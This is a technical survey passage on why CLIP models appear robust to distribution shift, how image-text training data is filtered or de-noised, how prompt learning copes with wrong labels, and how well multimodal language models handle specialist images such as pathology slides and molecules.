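Fang and colleagues tested five explanations: the size of the training set, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, the contrastive loss and the choice of images. Earlier studies had already addressed size, finding that training on a random subset of the same dataset lowers a model's accuracy but doesn't change its effective robustness.

To test whether captions explained CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues traced 463,622 of ImageNet's labelled training photographs back to Flickr and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written. They trained one model on the photographs and these texts with CLIP's loss, and another with the same image encoder architecture on the photographs and their class labels. Both kinds of model showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted datasets, and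 neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

However, these models were so weak that a difference would have been hard to see. The best one trained on captions alone reached 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. A second experiment is more convincing because it used YFCC, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce robustness. Fang and colleagues compared CLIP training with a method that makes almost no use of language. They first trained a model on the images alone with SimCLR, which trains an encoder to give two altered copies of the same picture similar vectors. They then trained the model to classify 1.7 million of the images, using any ImageNet class name that appeared in the caption as the label.

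| Training on YFCC | ImageNet | Average on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets. The captions still supplied useful labels, but a model did not need to learn from their full wording to become robust.

The contrastive loss did not explain the result either. Models trained on ImageNet images with SimCLR and two similar methods had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues also ran over a hundred tests of the prompts, using different class names and templates, including templates made of random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as random answers would have done.

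The remaining possible cause was the training images. Models trained on YFCC had higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet, with or without a language model. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of web images. But they compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity by itself, so their experiments show that the choice of images matters a great deal but not which property of the images is responsible.

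CLIP's advantage is also easy to lose. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), its effective robustness dropped significantly after researchers trained only a new final layer on ImageNet and left the image encoder unchanged.

### Why more sources can mean less robustness

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found in *Quality Not Quantity* that combining training data from several sources usually does not make a model more robust, which suggests that diversity alone is not enough. They trained CLIP models on six collections of images and texts: YFCC, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, a selection of Reddit forums, and two collections from the wider web, LAION and Conceptual Captions. No source was best on every test. The Reddit images, mostly photographs, gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, and Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch.

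They then combined 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION. Models trained on this mixture were less robust than models trained on 15 million pairs from the better source, but more robust than models trained on 15 million from the worse one. Changing the proportions shifted robustness smoothly between these two levels. Training on all 30 million pairs gave the same intermediate robustness as the smaller mixture, so the drop in robustness did not come from having fewer examples of the better source.

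Nguyen and colleagues also derive this dilution in a simple mathematical model of classification. As a rough example, suppose a classifier recognises animals by outline and texture. After training on one source, it gives outline a weight of 0.8 and texture 0.2, while training on another gives 0.4 and 0.6. If training on both produces the average, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. On line drawings, where texture is useless, the combined model does better than one trained on the second source and worse than one trained on the first.

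A developer may still want the larger mixture, because more data can raise accuracy on all the tests, and effective robustness excludes such gains. But variety of sources clearly did not make CLIP robust. A more plausible explanation is that some sources contain more images like those in a particular test, which raises the question of how unfamiliar the test images were to CLIP.

### Were the test images really unfamiliar?

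ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R contain images chosen to differ from ImageNet, but these may still resemble some of the few hundred million web images that a CLIP model learns from. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, a public dataset of the kind used to train CLIP models. ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but 35% of those with no close match.

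This difference does not prove that the duplicates caused the high scores, since a typical, easily recognised sketch is probably also more common on the web. The researchers therefore removed the similar images and retrained CLIP. They measured similarity as the cosine between the vectors that an existing CLIP model produces for two images. For each test image, they found the closest match in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was closer, so that the test images were no more similar to CLIP's new training data than to ImageNet's.

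Deleting 8.3 million close matches from about 201 million training images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. The trend line for ordinary ImageNet models predicts about 14% on sketches for a model this accurate on ImageNet. Effective robustness, the accuracy above that prediction, fell from roughly 36 points to 31, so the close matches accounted for about a seventh of it. On ImageNet-R, a separate deletion of 5.7 million images lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

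However, the test only removed a sketch of a dog if it closely resembled a sketch in the test set. It left many sketches of cats, chairs and even other dogs, from which a model can learn how sketches in general depict things. Most of the same researchers addressed this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches) or ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of a deduplicated version of LAION and at least 6.4% of the earlier study's cleaned dataset, so most of them had survived the deletion.

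The researchers then built a training set of 57 million natural images, using strict thresholds to keep renditions out, and compared it with other sets of the same size. They also removed photographs from the rendition tests and renditions from the photograph tests. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training set | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
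| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The proportional loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone would probably not make up for it. Adding only renditions to the natural-only set restored the accuracy, so that set's lack of the ambiguous images found in a random sample cannot explain the loss.

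This weakens the 2021 claim much more than removing close matches did. CLIP seems to be robust to sketches and paintings mostly because it was trained on sketches and paintings. Natural images helped a little. A model trained on many of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests.

The claim is better supported for photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on natural images was about as robust, given its accuracy, as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Even this advantage may come from familiar material, since web photographs presumably include many odd angles and cluttered rooms. This would be hard to check because, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) point out, removing a whole kind of image requires a clear definition of that kind, and it is unclear what the photographs in ImageNet-A have in common.

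### Tests built around CLIP's own shortcuts

All of these tests, most obviously ImageNet-A, began with the weaknesses of ImageNet models, so they may miss weaknesses particular to CLIP. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test from CLIP's mistakes. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then measured how accurately one CLIP model recognised each animal against each background. If accuracy for an animal varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, they put the photographs with the easiest background in one group and those with the hardest in another. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

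The CLIP model that the researchers used for this selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. For vultures, it scored 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Its overall drop, from 67.1% to 37.0%, is inflated because the researchers chose the groups by its scores. Other CLIP models, which the researchers did not use for the selection, still lost between 9 and 24 percentage points.

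ImageNet models often lost less accuracy than CLIP models. The table compares models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs. In the model names, ViT is a type of transformer for images, B and L stand for base and large, and the number after the slash is the patch size in pixels.

| Model | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% |
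| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds. The difference of almost 5 points in the middle comparison supports this, but OpenAI's smaller CLIP model did as well as VGG-11. The selection also favours the ImageNet models, just as ImageNet-A puts them at a disadvantage. The results do show that CLIP's advantage is not general, because it disappears when the test uses shortcuts that CLIP learned from the web.

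Larger CLIP models had smaller drops. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 24.2 points for one of the smallest and 10.6 for the largest. More data of the same kind helped little. For CLIP ViT-L/14, increasing the training set from 400 million to about 2 billion LAION pairs reduced the drop only from 17.6 to 16.0 points, while training on DataComp-1B, a strictly filtered collection, reduced it to 9.4. This fits the earlier evidence that the content of a dataset matters more than its size.

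The background may not be the whole explanation. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut the animals out of the CounterAnimal photographs and put them on plain grey. They used the correct label to choose the best cut-out, which should favour CLIP. The gap between easy and hard photographs still remained above 5 points for every CLIP model they tested, and stayed at around 10 for the DataComp model in the table. The animals themselves must therefore differ between the two groups. For instance, a vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually doesn't.

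The background clearly matters in tests that combine the same objects with different backgrounds. Waterbirds consists of images of cut-out birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, according to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022). Rubinstein and colleagues tested a larger CLIP model on the same images. Using the correct label to cut out the birds raised its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 83.6% to 96.0%. A version that had to find the bird without the label reached only 86.8%, so the remaining difficulty is mainly in deciding which part of the image to look at.

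*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) presents a method that removes background features from the model instead of the image. It breaks down the weights in the last four layers of a CLIP model into 4,096 directions and describes each one in words. GPT-5-mini rates how closely each description relates to backgrounds or locations, and the method switches off the directions rated 3 or higher out of 5. If CLIP also relies on typical poses, as the CounterAnimal results suggest, the method would not remove that shortcut.

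Some of CLIP's remaining weaknesses come from language. *From What to How* (2025) identified over 220 cases in which part of a CLIP model responds strongly to the wrong thing. Some involve misleading objects or scenes, while others come from text in the picture or from ambiguous class names, such as "crane" for both a bird and a machine. CLIP handled misleading visual cues better than linear classifiers did, but it was much worse with ambiguous names and text in images. Its advantage on visual cues seems to conflict with CounterAnimal, and the choice of test cases may again explain the difference. Larger CLIP models did better in this study too.

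### Can captions protect against shortcuts?

Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that contrastive training can learn backgrounds as readily as objects. Their theoretical setting has two classes, and each image shares two features with its caption, one for the object and one for the background. The object feature has an average strength of 1 and a variance of σ²(obj), and the background feature has an average strength of μ and a variance of σ²(bg). In a share p of the training pairs, the object appears with its typical background. The encoders are linear, and the loss is a simplified form of CLIP's.

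After training, the object and the background count towards the answer with these weights:

$$w_{\text{obj}} = 1+\sigma_{\text{obj}}^2, \qquad w_{\text{bg}} = 2\mu p - 1$$

If a test image shows an object against the other class's background, the two features support different answers. For large training sets, the error rate is then at least about

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_{\text{obj}}-w_{\text{bg}}}{\sqrt{w_{\text{obj}}^2\sigma_{\text{obj}}^2+w_{\text{bg}}^2\sigma_{\text{bg}}^2}}\right)$$

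where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Suppose the object feature has a variance of 1, the background has an average strength of 2 and a variance of 0.25, and p is almost 1. The weights are then 2 for the object and 3 for the background. The fraction is −1/2.5 = −0.4, so the model is wrong on at least 66% of the images with a misleading background. With the typical background, the weights add up instead of competing, and accuracy is at least Φ(5/2.5), or 98%. The model would look excellent on a test set that resembles its training data.

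The argument depends on the strong assumptions that the background is a stronger signal than the object and matches it in nearly all training pairs. The result also shows only that contrastively trained models can learn a shortcut, as ordinary classifiers do. To compare the two, Wang and colleagues trained existing CLIP models further on images of nine kinds of object, each of which had its own background colour in 80% of its images. Models trained with CLIP's loss were no more robust to new colours than models trained on class labels.

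Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) also cite theoretical work by Xue and colleagues as evidence that rich captions seem to contribute to robustness. One possible reason is that a detailed caption describes the background separately from the animal. If every snowy photograph is captioned only "polar bear", the model can associate those words with the snow as easily as with the bear. Captions such as "a polar bear on grass" and "a fox in the snow" help the model connect snow with the word "snow" instead.

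The experiments so far give this idea little support, but they are not very good tests of it. Fang and colleagues used text that photographers had written for their pictures on Flickr, which often does not describe the scene. For example, a picture of a rocking chair was titled "Silent Rocker". Wang and colleagues found that captions naming the background colour did not help, but these captions all followed one template, and the models had already learned from hundreds of millions of ordinary web captions. A fairer test would be to train two models from scratch on the same images, one with detailed descriptions and one with class names, and compare them on objects in unusual surroundings.

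## What does training on mismatched image-text pairs do to a model?

Most CLIP-type training sets take their captions from web pages, and many of these captions do not describe the image. The usual source is alt-text, which web pages include for people who cannot see the picture. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, where 10.9% of the home-page images with alt-text had uninformative text such as "blank". Site owners also write alt-text to rank higher in search results, so it may advertise a product instead of describing the photograph. Other captions are image dimensions ("1920x1080") or filenames, although a filename like "file london barge race 2 jpg" is still of some use.

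### The effect of one wrong pair

How strongly the contrastive loss pulls a pair together or pushes it apart depends on $p_{ij}$, the probability that the model assigns to caption j given image i. Leaving aside the scaling of vectors to length 1, the half of the loss that picks a caption for image i moves the image vector in this direction:

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[(1-p_{ii})\,v_i-\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}\,v_j\Big]$$

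A mismatched pair can affect a model much more than a correct one. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign has the caption "our holiday in Osaka", and another pair in the batch has the caption "a red stop sign". A partly trained model gives the holiday caption a probability of 0.02 and the sign caption 0.90. The loss then pulls the photograph towards the holiday caption with a strength of 0.98 and pushes it away from the sign caption with a strength of 0.90. It also moves the holiday caption's vector towards the photograph's and the sign caption's vector away from it. If the photograph had come with the sign caption, the pull would have been only 0.10, because the model had already learned that match.

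Even with clean data, contrastive training can push an image away from a caption that fits it, because a batch may contain two photographs of stop signs. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, reduced their batch size from 16,384 to 2,048 when they fine-tuned on small datasets, where such overlaps are more common. In pretraining on web data, however, comparing each image with fewer of the other captions in its batch lowered accuracy.

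Training survives many wrong pairs because random errors pull in different directions and partly cancel out. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove this for a simplified model with linear encoders and a linear loss. If a share η of n pairs match and the rest are random, the error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{n}}$$

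If only half the pairs match, the error doubles, and it takes four times as many pairs to compensate. A perfect filter would leave ηn matching pairs and an error proportional to 1/√(ηn), so collecting twice as many pairs would be enough. The calculation doesn't cover systematic errors. If thousands of watch photographs have the caption "free shipping", the errors are all in the same direction, so more data of the same kind won't remove them.

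### More data instead of cleaner data

Jia and colleagues relied on scale, training Google's ALIGN on 1.8 billion English image-text pairs. They used only simple filters, such as removing very short texts and texts attached to more than ten images. ALIGN reached 76.4% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, almost the same as CLIP, but used more than four times as many pairs.

They also compared raw data with Conceptual Captions, a heavily cleaned set of about 3 million pairs. They measured how often a model ranked a correct caption first for an image from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The model trained on the cleaned set did so for 18.9% of the images, compared with 8.1% for 3 million raw pairs, 15.8% for 6 million and 23.8% for 12 million. Cleaning therefore improved the result more than doubling the raw data did, but less than quadrupling it. The comparison slightly understates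 the benefit of cleaning, because the large model overfitted the cleaned set, and a smaller model trained on the same set reached 22.1%.

### Which pairs are worth keeping?

Filtering has since become standard. The most common filter is the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between an existing CLIP model's embeddings of an image and its caption. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for comparing filters fairly. Every filter selects from the same pool of web pairs, and the model and the amount of training are fixed. Each model trains on as many examples as the full pool contains, so it goes through a smaller selection several times. The table shows ImageNet accuracy at four scales, with compute in multiply-accumulate operations. The strictest filter keeps pairs that have a high CLIP score, an English caption and an image resembling those in ImageNet.

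| Pairs in the pool | Training compute | No filter | Top 30% by CLIP score | Strictest filter (about 11%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| 128 million | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.6% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| 1.28 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 45.9% | 57.8% | 63.1% |
| 12.8 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 72.3% | 76.4% | 79.2% |

Models trained on random subsets did worse than those trained on the full pool, so the gains came from which pairs the filters kept. Filtering by CLIP score worked best when it kept about 30% of the pairs. On the smallest pool, the strictest filter left only 1.4 million pairs, and models trained on them did worse than those trained on pairs filtered by CLIP score alone.

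ImageNet accuracy overstates the benefit of the strictest filter, which selects images for their resemblance to ImageNet. Averaged over 38 tests, this filter was 1.3 points better than filtering by CLIP score at the largest scale and no better with 128 million pairs. Filtering also helped on unfamiliar images. At the largest scale, the strictest filter raised average accuracy on six shifted versions of ImageNet from 61.2% to 67.9%. The gain on ImageNet itself was about the same, so the filter seems to have improved accuracy in general, with no extra benefit for robustness.

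Later filters improve on the CLIP score. The score rewards images that merely contain the caption as printed text, so T-MARS masks this text before scoring. Data filtering networks (DFNs) are CLIP models trained as filters. According to *HyperCLIP* (2024), the best-known DFN learned from 357 million human-verified pairs. *Filter Like You Test* (Shechter and Carmon, 2025) instead trains a scoring model, FLYT, which gives each pair in a batch a weight. A CLIP model takes one training step with those weights, and its error on labelled examples, such as ImageNet's training images, then shows which weights should have been higher.

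They compared filters on DataComp's 128-million pool, of which they could download 119 million pairs.

| Filter | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| DataComp's best baseline | 30.5% | 32.8% |
| DFN | 36.7% | 36.4% |
| DFN combined with two other filters | 38.1% | 37.8% |
| FLYT alone | 31.6% | 32.3% |
| FLYT combining 12 other scores | 35.9% | 37.1% |
| The same, with the best pairs repeated more often | 40.1% | 37.5% |

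The last method has the highest ImageNet accuracy but not the highest average, probably because it learned what to select partly from ImageNet. Unlike DFN, which depends on private data, it uses only public resources. Much of its ImageNet gain came from repeating pairs during training, some up to 56 times.

### What strict filters discard

A low score can mean that the caption is wrong or that the filter model doesn't recognise what the image shows, so an accurate caption for a rare plant may score as low as an advertisement. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) makes the same point about training loss. The loss separates noisy pairs from clean ones fairly well, but when it is measured once with a single model, it hardly separates noisy pairs from difficult ones.

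Filtering also removes accurate captions in other languages. DataComp's strictest filter, for example, would reject a photograph of a Japanese stop sign with a correct Japanese caption because of the caption's language. A 2026 textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, still lists keeping only a target language as a typical cleaning step. Yet a model can train on other languages with little loss of performance in English. Jia and colleagues trained a second ALIGN on 1.8 billion pairs in over 100 languages. Its average recall in matching images with English captions was 90.2%, compared with 92.2% for the English-only model, and it reached 84.1% in German.

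Hong and colleagues examined which pairs CLIP-score filtering removes from DataComp's pool, using automatic labels to infer whom or what each pair was about. The filter more often excluded pairs relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries, and some of these groups were already underrepresented in the pool. The audit does not show how much worse the resulting models are for these groups.

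Stricter filtering by similarity also stops helping with some skills. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) attributes this to using one score for the whole caption, which doesn't show whether each phrase matters. A caption such as "a dog under a table" may score well because the image contains a dog and a table, even if the dog is on the table. The paper's method first removes gross mismatches, then replaces individual phrases with a meaningless word and keeps the captions whose scores change most. Training on the selected half of the data improved results on a test of relations between objects by 1.9 points over training on all the data, and by 1.0 point over training on an equally large subset selected by similarity alone.

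### Repairing captions

Repairing a caption keeps an image that a filter would discard. BLIP, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, combines a filter that removes texts that don't match their images with a captioning model that writes new ones. But the captioning model can describe only what it recognises, so it may label a rare plant "a green plant" and omit its name. Translating foreign-language captions avoids this problem. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) found that translated captions gave better models than the originals, but only if the whole pool was filtered again after translation. Otherwise the selection still reflects the filter's bias towards English.

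### Small datasets with mismatched pairs

A dataset of 30,000 pairs is too small to throw most of them away, so noisy-correspondence learning is designed to find the mismatched pairs during training and reduce their influence. An early method, the Noisy Correspondence Rectifier (NCR, 2021), first trains briefly on all the pairs. Networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions, so at this stage mismatched pairs mostly have higher losses than matching ones. NCR uses this difference to split the data into likely matches and likely mismatches. It trains two networks, each of which splits the data for the other, because a single network would tend to reinforce its own mistakes.

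The suspect pairs then get a softer target. An ordinary matching loss requires an image's own caption to score higher than another caption by a margin α. In a simple version of the softer loss, an estimate y between 0 and 1 of how well the pair matches shrinks that margin:

$$\ell=\max\big(0,\; y\alpha - s_{\text{own}} + s_{\text{other}}\big)$$

With α = 0.2, a trusted pair (y = 1) must score at least 0.2 higher in similarity than its negatives, while a suspect pair with y = 0.1 must score only 0.02 higher. Methods differ mainly in how they estimate y. BiCro (2023), for example, checks whether similar images also have similar captions.

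These methods work well when researchers create the mismatches by shuffling captions. *ReCon* (2025) reports tests on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, with 20% to 60% of the pairs mismatched. In one test, a method that doesn't account for noise ranked a correct caption first for 59.1% of the images, compared with 73.5% for NCR and 78.1% for BiCro. With 80% of the captions shuffled, the method in *PCSR* (2025) still reached 63.1%, while CREAM, an earlier method, reached 58.7%.

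Real mismatches are probably harder to find than shuffled ones, because a web caption often comes from the same page as the image and shares its topic. A shuffled caption might describe an aircraft under a photograph of a dog. Shuffling also produces far more noise than some real collections contain. *BiCro* (2023) gives an estimate that 3% to 20% of the pairs in Conceptual Captions are weakly matched or mismatched.

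Results on real web noise support this objection. *PC²* (2024) scores methods by the sum of six recall percentages, so the maximum is 600. On NoW, a dataset with naturally occurring mismatches, NCR scored 136.5 and a method without noise handling scored 131.4. In the shuffled Flickr30K test above, the corresponding scores were 491.1 and 414.0. The method without noise handling differs between the two tests, and NoW is much harder overall, so it is uncertain how much smaller NCR's advantage is on real noise. Researchers still rely on shuffling. For instance, *Robust Remote Sensing Image-Text Retrieval with Noisy Correspondence* (2026) shuffles 20% to 80% of the captions of satellite and aerial images.

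### Wrong labels in few-shot sets

Wrong labels are especially harmful in few-shot sets because each class has so few examples. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, tested how well prompt learning copes with such errors. Prompt learning trains a few vectors placed before the class name in the text input and leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged. The researchers took 16 labelled images per class, replaced 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the labels at random, and compared prompt learning with several methods, including a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of their eight datasets.

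| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | Prompt learning: no wrong labels | 12.5% wrong | 50% wrong | Linear classifier: no wrong labels | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 85.8 | 87.9 | 84.6 | 73.1 | 81.5 | 44.2 |
| Food | 77.3 | 77.0 | 73.6 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 34.4 |
| Textures | 42.3 | 62.9 | 58.9 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 34.9 |
| Human actions | 61.5 | 73.1 | 68.7 | 60.9 | 71.9 | 38.0 |
| Aircraft | 17.3 | 27.1 | 25.1 | 19.1 | 34.5 | 17.4 |

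Prompt learning tolerated wrong labels much better than the linear classifier. But with half the labels wrong, training left it worse than zero-shot CLIP on five of the eight datasets, though by less than one point on two of them. On three, including pets and food, it was already worse with one label in eight wrong. Prompt learning is also less flexible than the linear classifier, which was more accurate on aircraft until half the labels were wrong.

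The model seems to tolerate wrong labels mostly because the class names are fixed. All classes share the trained vectors, so the model cannot easily move "beagle" towards one mislabelled photograph without also moving the other breeds. When Wu and colleagues also trained the vectors for the class names, accuracy on pets with half the labels wrong fell from 73.1% to 50.5%.

A different loss helps further. The usual loss, −log p, grows without limit as the probability p of the given label approaches zero, so wrong labels have a large influence. Wu and colleagues replaced it with

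$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad q=0.7$$

This multiplies each example's usual gradient by $p^{0.7}$. A label to which the model assigns p = 0.01 keeps about 4% of its influence, while one with p = 0.8 keeps 86%. *NLPrompt* (2024) also reports better noise tolerance with mean absolute error, which corresponds to q = 1. Both losses depend on the model's initial predictions, so they may also reduce the influence of correct labels for classes that CLIP recognises poorly.

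People tend to confuse similar classes, so random errors may again be too easy a test. Wu and colleagues therefore also replaced half the labels with the wrong class that CLIP ranked highest. These errors lowered prompt learning's accuracy by 6.6 points more than random errors did on pets, where many breeds look alike, but by less than 2 points more on food, textures and human actions. A linear classifier lost 3 to 5 points more than with random errors on each of the four datasets.

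## How well do multimodal language models handle unfamiliar kinds of image?

Multimodal language models recognise common objects well, even in drawings and paintings, but in early 2024 they did little better than chance on microscope slides and diagrams of molecules. Newer models are much better at slides but still make serious mistakes.

In *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models, including GPT-4V, Google's Gemini and, for comparison, CLIP, on 20 datasets without giving them any examples. Nine models scored 96% or more on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of common objects. Gemini also identified 68.2% of the animals in iWildCam, a set of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, sorted into 206 categories. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' training data already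 included such pictures.

The models did far worse on specialist images. In Camelyon17, the task is to decide whether a small piece of a lymph node slide contains a tumour, so guessing gets half the answers right. Twelve of the 13 models in this part of the study scored between 46% and 57%. On four sets of molecule images, where the task is to decide whether a molecule is active against a biological target, GPT-4V scored 42% to 44% and Gemini 49% to 52%. On Fmow, where the task is to identify what a building or piece of land in a satellite image is used for, Gemini had the best score, at only 26.8%.

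Some of the low scores must have a cause other than lack of knowledge. Kosmos-2 scored 0% on all four molecule tests, which is nearly impossible for a model that picks one of two answers at random. It probably gave answers that the researchers could not match to either option. Many other scores are exactly 50%, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer to a balanced set of questions.

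### Three explanations

Zhang and colleagues considered three reasons for the failures. A model might misinterpret the technical terms in the question, its encoder might not extract the relevant visual details, or the model might fail to connect the terms to the details even when it processes both correctly. They conclude that the third problem, which they call a mapping deficiency, is the main one.

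One test for misunderstood terms added an introduction to each question that described the field and explained every category. Accuracy fell by an average of about 4 points across ten models, but some results changed much more, in both directions. The introduction raised LLaVA's accuracy on HAM10000, a collection of skin photographs with seven diagnoses, from 36.3% to 62.1%, and Gemini's on CT scans of lungs from 49.8% to 69.7%, so misunderstood terms may well have mattered in some of the tests. GPT-4V's accuracy on one of the molecule tests fell from 42.1% to 5.0%, again far below chance, so the longer prompt probably changed the form of its answers.

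A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors scored 84.0% on the skin photographs, 83.0% on the CT scans and 76.0% on one set of molecules, while GPT-4V scored 53.0%, 43.2% and 42.1%. CLIP's vectors therefore contain information that separates these classes, even though zero-shot CLIP could not use it.

This doesn't show that the chat models had the same information and failed to use it. The classifier learned from labelled images of each kind, while the chat models saw none. GPT-4V and Gemini also have their own encoders, and even if these detect the right details, the projector may lose them before they reach the language model. A classifier can also exploit accidental differences within a collection, such as the scanner that produced the images of one class. The classifier scored 100% on Fmow, which is hard to believe and casts some doubt on the other figures. The comparison also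 leaves out Camelyon17.

A more direct test of the connection between terms and images is to change one word in a caption. Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) did this for 65,464 medical captions in *Medical-Checklist*, for example replacing "plain x-ray" with "arteriography", and asked models to choose the correct version. Four fairly old medical models were less accurate than the researchers expected. However, most of the altered captions make no medical sense even without the image, so the models may also know the terms poorly.

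### Newer models

A few months later, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Jiang, Irvin and colleagues, 2024) tested the newer models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on several of the same datasets, which is the fairest way to measure progress. It also tested them with labelled examples in the prompt, in some cases nearly 2,000. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The results for GPT-4V and the older Gemini are for the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. The columns with examples give the best score across all the numbers of examples tried.

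| Dataset | Guessing | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with examples | Gemini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | 50 | 46.2 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 50.2 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 14 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 41.0 | 33.3 | 56.5 |
| DrugOOD Assay (molecules) | 50 | 42.1 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 52.2 | 48.0 | 55.5 |

Without examples, both newer models were clearly better than chance at detecting tumours, even though the test had only 100 images and a standard error of over 4 points. Their training data may have included some of this public dataset. The apparent decline on skin photographs probably comes from the mix of diagnoses in the test. Jiang and colleagues used equal numbers of each diagnosis, whereas an uneven mix favours a model that often gives the most common one. On molecules, the newer models were still at chance. Their best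 score, 55% on 200 images, is within the range expected from guessing, especially as the highest of several attempts.

Satellite images gave mixed results. The two newer models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both identified about 91% of the images in UCMerced, which has 21 types of land use. On EuroSAT, which has only ten types of land, GPT-4o scored 55.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 36.2%. A likely reason is EuroSAT's low resolution, with each pixel covering about ten metres of ground. The satellite and molecule results are from 2024, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

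*EviPathBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify what is shown in pieces of a tissue slide. Gemini-3-Flash scored 63.5% and the next four models all exceeded 52%, while guessing would score 25%. Open models also score higher when they can see the slides. In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026), Gemma-3-27B averaged 56.8% with images and 34.2% without.

Specialised training does not guarantee a better result. In *EviPathBench*, the pathology models Patho-R1 and Quilt-LLaVA scored 20% to 22% and about 7% respectively. Such low scores suggest that these models, like kosmos-2, had trouble with the format of the task. Other specialised models do well. *From Multi-Resolution Cells to Gigapixel Whole Slide Images Foundation Model* (2026) introduces one that averaged 83.7% on 13 datasets without examples, and its encoder averaged 92.8% with a trained linear classifier.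 If the two averages cover the same datasets, training on labels added about 9 points, much less than the gaps of around 30 to 40 points between a trained classifier and GPT-4V in 2024.

*DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 31 pathologists. Its test has 300 cases from six countries, and the answers are not public, which makes it harder for models to learn them in training. GPT-5 showed no significant difference from expert pathologists in one of six tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro in two, and PathChat+, a pathology model, in four. The experts reviewed only 115 of the cases, so a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

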